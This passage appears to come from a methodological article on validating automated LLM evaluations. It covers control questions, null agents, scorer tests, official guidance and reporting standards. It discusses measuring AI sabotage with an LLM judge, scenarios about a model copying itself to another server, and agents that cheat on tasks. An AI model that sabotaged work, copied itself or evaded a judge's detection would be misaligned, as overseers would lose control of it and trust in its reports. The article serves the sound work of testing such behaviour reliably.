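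Those conditions also help when repairing an evaluation, especially the last, since a score can rise by chance while the repaired code never runs. But an evaluator can't require the score to improve, because a correct repair may lower it. A tool that checks only lost points will also miss a scorer that passes wrong answers. In *Trace-to-Architecture*, the same LLM agent wrote the conditions and decided whether the repair had met them, without review by a researcher. When an evaluation supports an important decision, someone else should decide whether the repair meets the conditions.

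Rules written in advance still leave some decisions for later, and the evaluator can disclose these. Xu and Chen published their rules before testing and listed the exceptions. They had waived a stopping rule once and settled an ambiguous rule after seeing the results. On a narrower reading of that rule, one of their four failed predictions would have been inconclusive. In a later study, they forgot to record digital fingerprints of the exact prompts before the first test call, so they presented all of its results as descriptive rather than confirmed.

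## What is common practice, and what to report

Few evaluators have to run the checks described so far. The closest thing to a requirement is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) reports that an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects what the model did in the test and not a fault in the test itself, and externally valid if it also holds outside the test. Control results are direct evidence of internal validity. Reproducibility is weaker evidence, because rerunning the same code repeats the same faults.

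### Official guidance

The Network's members are nine countries and the EU. Its guidance, from July 2026, is for outside organisations that run existing tests with automatic grading. It excludes agent tests and "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A sabotage test is both, so the guidance doesn't cover it.

Several of its recommendations match the checks in earlier sections. It advises evaluators to start with small trial runs, keep full logs of both the model and any LLM judge, and read transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs". It also advises comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. None of its steps includes a null agent or a question with a known answer.

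Without such controls, the trial runs can't show much. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, which can expose a wrong chat template or a degraded copy of the model. But the exploratory set it suggests for this typically has only two to five items. If the published score is 80%, the model will get three or fewer of five items right 26% of the time even when the evaluation is working. If a fault has cut accuracy to 50%, the model will still get at least four right 19% of the time. Five control questions would distinguish these cases better, because the model gets nearly all of them right when the evaluation is working.

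Trial runs should also confirm that results are "broadly in the expected range". This check catches faults that produce surprising results, but it misses a broken evaluation that returns an expected score of zero. Reading the failed runs has the same weakness, because if a safety test counts every reply as safe, there are no failed runs to read. Reading a few transcripts chosen at random would cover that case.

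Evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on separate data. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. For a 100-item test, that leaves about 25 items for the final result, and 0 of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. To support a claim of zero, a small test therefore needs to include more items or use fewer of them for tuning.

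The Network's guidance builds on AI 800-2, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it in January 2026 as an initial public draft, open for comment until the end of March, and described the practices as voluntary. The Network was still linking to the draft in July. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST wants evaluators to state what they are measuring, give confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

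Confidence intervals can't reveal a fault that affects every item, such as the truncated answers in the Turkish test. NIST has since published a statistical method, demonstrated on 22 models and three benchmarks, that often estimates uncertainty more precisely, but it can't reveal such a fault either.

NIST's advice on transcripts applies more directly to the evaluation itself. To deal with agents that cheat, NIST suggests reviewing transcripts with the help of AI tools and closing loopholes in the tasks. Its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* presents the same tools as a way to find measurement problems in general.

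The most detailed list of instrument checks comes from academic researchers. Zhu and colleagues wrote their Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 agent benchmarks, and gave each of the ten they audited one point for every item it satisfied. Besides the flaws in tasks and scoring, all ten had limitations in how they reported results. Many of the checklist's clauses describe a property that a control can test:

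| Clause | Control that tests it |
|---|---|
| "Considers expressions semantically equivalent to ground truth" | The reference answer in several forms |
| "Handles negation modifiers used by agents" | "The answer is not B", where B is correct |
| "Is robust against systematically listing all possible answers" | A reply that contains every option |
| "Minimizes the possibility of success by random guessing" | A random agent and one for each constant answer |
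| "Ground truth is complex to prevent trivial state modifications" | A do-nothing agent |

A developer can tick these clauses after reading the code, but running the control gives a number others can check. The checklist also recommends using an automatic solver to prove the tasks are possible, and examining odd results in pilot runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Even when a benchmark satisfies every item, an evaluator who runs it with the wrong chat template can get wrong scores.

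Putting these sources together with the agent frameworks from earlier sections gives this picture:

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Evidence of internal validity, by any method | Required under the EU code |
| Comparing an LLM judge with people | Recommended by the Network and by Zhu and colleagues |
| Reading transcripts | Recommended by the Network and NIST |
| Running a reference solution | Recommended by Zhu and colleagues, and built into Harbor and Inspect |
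| Running a do-nothing agent | Required by Abundant AI's guide for reviewing tasks |
| Control questions for the model | Absent from the Network's guidance |

### What harnesses and benchmark papers provide

An evaluator might hope that the harness does some of this checking. Zhao and colleagues studied 57 harnesses, taking 45 from a curated list and finding the rest through GitHub searches. They kept only search results with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and some activity in the past year. They read the documentation, ran some components and collected 19,638 user reports. LLM classifiers then sorted the reports by stage and cause, and their agreement with human labels was above 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

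The largest share of the problems, 41.4%, arose where the harness loads models, data and judges. In the scoring stage, missing input checks caused 22.5% of the problems, making them the second most common cause after wrong calculations. One such check is a line of code that stops the run when a field is empty, which would have caught the missing passages in the refund example.

Only 13 of the 57 harnesses (22.8%) estimated the uncertainty of a score. Five could warn users when a score fell between runs. Such a warning would help with a new fault, but not with one present from the start or one that raises the score. These counts come mainly from documentation, so they may miss undocumented features. They also weight obscure and widely used harnesses equally.

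Published papers often give too little detail for a reader to make up the difference. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports of a SWE-bench Verified score for what was nominally the same model. The scores were about ten points apart, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still couldn't tell which to cite. They went on to score twelve benchmark papers on five fields:

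- the exact version of the benchmark, its items and its grader
- the harness, including the tools, the stopping rule and the software environment
- the model's settings, including the date of the run
- the cost
- a count of failures by type

Each field scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.38 for eight agent benchmarks and 0.66 for four older static ones. None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the software environment. The original SWE-bench paper, for example, scored 0.5 for its version and its settings and 0 for its harness.

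This is a small pilot study. One person scored each paper once, and the researchers left out three other sources because they couldn't get enough of the text. Changing a few disputed scores wouldn't close the gap between the agent and static-test averages, since raising one agent paper from 0 to 0.5 on one field changes the agent average by only about 0.01. But the scoring leaves out fields that don't apply, and a static test may have no agent harness to describe, so the two averages may not cover the same fields.

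A full score would mean that a competent reader could try to repeat the run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that a full score wouldn't make the result trustworthy, and none of their five fields covers control results. The count of failures comes closest, because it separates refusals, timeouts and tool errors from wrong answers. For full marks on that field, a paper had to name the types of failure, count them and link them to tasks, so a paragraph of examples wasn't enough.

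### What a passed control leaves open

An instrument can pass all its controls and still measure the wrong thing. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines this problem in automated scientific discovery, where software proposes simpler descriptions of a physical system and a test decides which to accept. One standard test, closure, checks whether the simplified variables predict their own future without the original data. The counterpart of the empty agent on τ-bench is a description that turns every state of the system into zero. It passes easily because it predicts that zero will stay zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and a numerical problem caused the five failures.

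The remedy was a further test of whether the simplified description preserves quantities that the researchers had chosen beforehand:

preservation = 1 − (squared error of the recovered quantities / their squared variation around the mean)

A description that keeps everything scores 1, and a constant description scores 0 or less. With a pass mark of 0.5, this test rejected the empty description on all 129 systems. On 24 artificial systems with a known solution, the closure test alone accepted 47 of 72 null candidates. The two tests together rejected all 72 and accepted all 24 true solutions. When software estimated the solutions, 17 of its 24 estimates passed.

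Another experiment in the same paper shows why rejecting every null candidate isn't enough. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a language model's internal activations into "features", and often name each feature after the concept on which it is most active. The test accepted a name if the concept was more than four times as common where the feature was active as it was overall. All 16 null features failed this test. The researchers then removed accepted features from the model one at a time. For 45% of 405 features, removal harmed the model's predictions of the named concept more than its other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity.

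The other 55% could have the wrong names, or the removal test could be missing real effects. The positive control for the removal test was a set of directions in the model's activations that the researchers computed to influence the concept. In two of the four model configurations, removing these directions often had the wrong effect, so the control didn't validate the test there. In the other two, the test detected 90% of the directions and supported 40% of the named features. Dividing 40% by 90%, as in the correction for an LLM judge, gives about 44%, but this assumes that real features are as easy to detect as directions built to have an effect, which is doubtful. Switching features on where they are normally inactive supported 65% of them across all four configurations, so the result also depends on which effect the researchers look for.

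The figures themselves don't transfer to LLM evaluation. They come from small models (up to 410 million parameters for the language models) and from null candidates that the researchers chose. The three rates in the paper do have counterparts, though:

| Rate | What it measures in the paper | Counterpart in an LLM evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Null acceptance | Empty candidates that pass | Null-agent replies that the scorer passes |
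| Positive acceptance | Genuine candidates that pass | Reference answers that the scorer passes |
| Consequence agreement | Accepted candidates that a separate test supports | Results that hold up in a different kind of test |

Scorer tests and control questions don't measure whether a model's actions match its answers. For example, when scenarios ask a model whether it would copy itself to another server, an evaluation that passes every control, with a model that responds to the content, correctly records what the model says it would do. Most readers want to know what it would actually do. To find out, the evaluator could give the model a working copy command in the same scenarios and compare its actions with its answers. That test would need its own positive control, a run in which the model is told to copy itself and succeeds, because otherwise the evaluator could mistake a broken command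 for restraint.

The Network advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, which it calls the "measurement construct", before choosing a test. For the server scenarios, "stated willingness to copy itself" and "copying itself when it can" are different constructs, and the evaluation's title should name the one tested.

### A minimum report

A reader who wants to judge an evaluation needs seven entries besides the score. This example is for an invented sabotage test with 200 coding tasks, in which an LLM judge flagged nothing:

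| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Control results | The agent completed 19 of 20 easy tasks, and the other one timed out |
| Null-agent floor | The judge flagged 0 of 200 runs by a do-nothing agent, so doing nothing earns a perfect result |
| Engaged share | 158 of 200 runs (79%) reached a point where sabotage was possible |
| Extraction failures | 8 of those 158 verdicts were unreadable (5.1%) |
| Commonest answer | "No sabotage" in 150 of 150 readable verdicts, and in 109 of 150 on the labelled set |
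| Judge's error rates | It flagged 40 of 50 planted cases and 1 of 100 harmless ones |
| Sample transcripts | Ten chosen at random, the missed control and the eight runs with unreadable verdicts |

With these entries, readers can work out how much the zero proves and whether it is plausible. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/(150 × 0.8), or 2.5%, on the rate of sabotage in engaged runs, while 0 of 200 alone would have given 1.5%. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs will flag none of 150 about 22% of the time, so the zero isn't suspicious. The judge also didn't give the same answer every time, since it flagged 41 of the 150 labelled cases.

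Every entry should give counts as well as percentages. A 95% pass rate on the controls has a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 99% if it comes from 19 of 20, but about 91% to 97% if it comes from 190 of 200. If the evaluator skipped a check, the entry should read "not measured" so that readers don't assume the check was passed.

The report also has to identify the model and software used. The Network recommends recording the model version, the company that hosted it, the exact version of the code and all the settings. Moghadasi and Ghaderi add the date, because a host can switch the model behind a name without telling users. They also recommend identifying the software environment by a digital fingerprint of its contents rather than a version label, because someone can later attach the same label to different contents.

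### If there is time for only three checks

Outside evaluators often have little money, and the Network treats the question of which steps they should keep as open. These three are probably the best value:

1. Give the scorer a correct answer, an empty answer and a wrong answer for each item. With ordinary scoring code this needs no model calls. With an LLM judge, ten planted cases and ten harmless ones are enough to find out whether it works at all.
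2. Send 20 balanced control questions through the whole pipeline, with at least half requiring the answer that the result says never occurs.
3. Read ten complete records chosen at random, from the prompt the model received to the final score.

Each can catch a fault that the other two may miss, as some of the faults from earlier sections show:

| Fault | Scorer test | Control questions | Ten records |
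|---|---|---|---|
| An empty reply passes impossible tasks | Yes | No | Only if a record contains one |
| The prompts lack their answer options | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model answers "no" to everything | No | Yes | Only if some items call for "yes" |
| A token limit truncated the false answers in a labelled set | No | No | Yes |
| An agent sends refusals through the answer tool in 30% of its runs | No | Not if it accepts the easy questions | Yes, in 97% of samples |

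Reading records is the most flexible of the three checks, but ten records are too few to catch rare faults reliably. A fault that affects 5% of the items will not appear in any of the ten about 60% of the time. Fixed answers and planted cases also take almost no effort to repeat after a change of model or settings, while someone has to read new records each time.

If there is time for another check, the next one to add for an agent test is the share of runs in which the agent engaged with the task. For a test with an LLM judge, it is a larger labelled set, because ten planted cases can expose a judge that detects nothing but are too few to distinguish one that detects 60% of cases from one that detects 90%.
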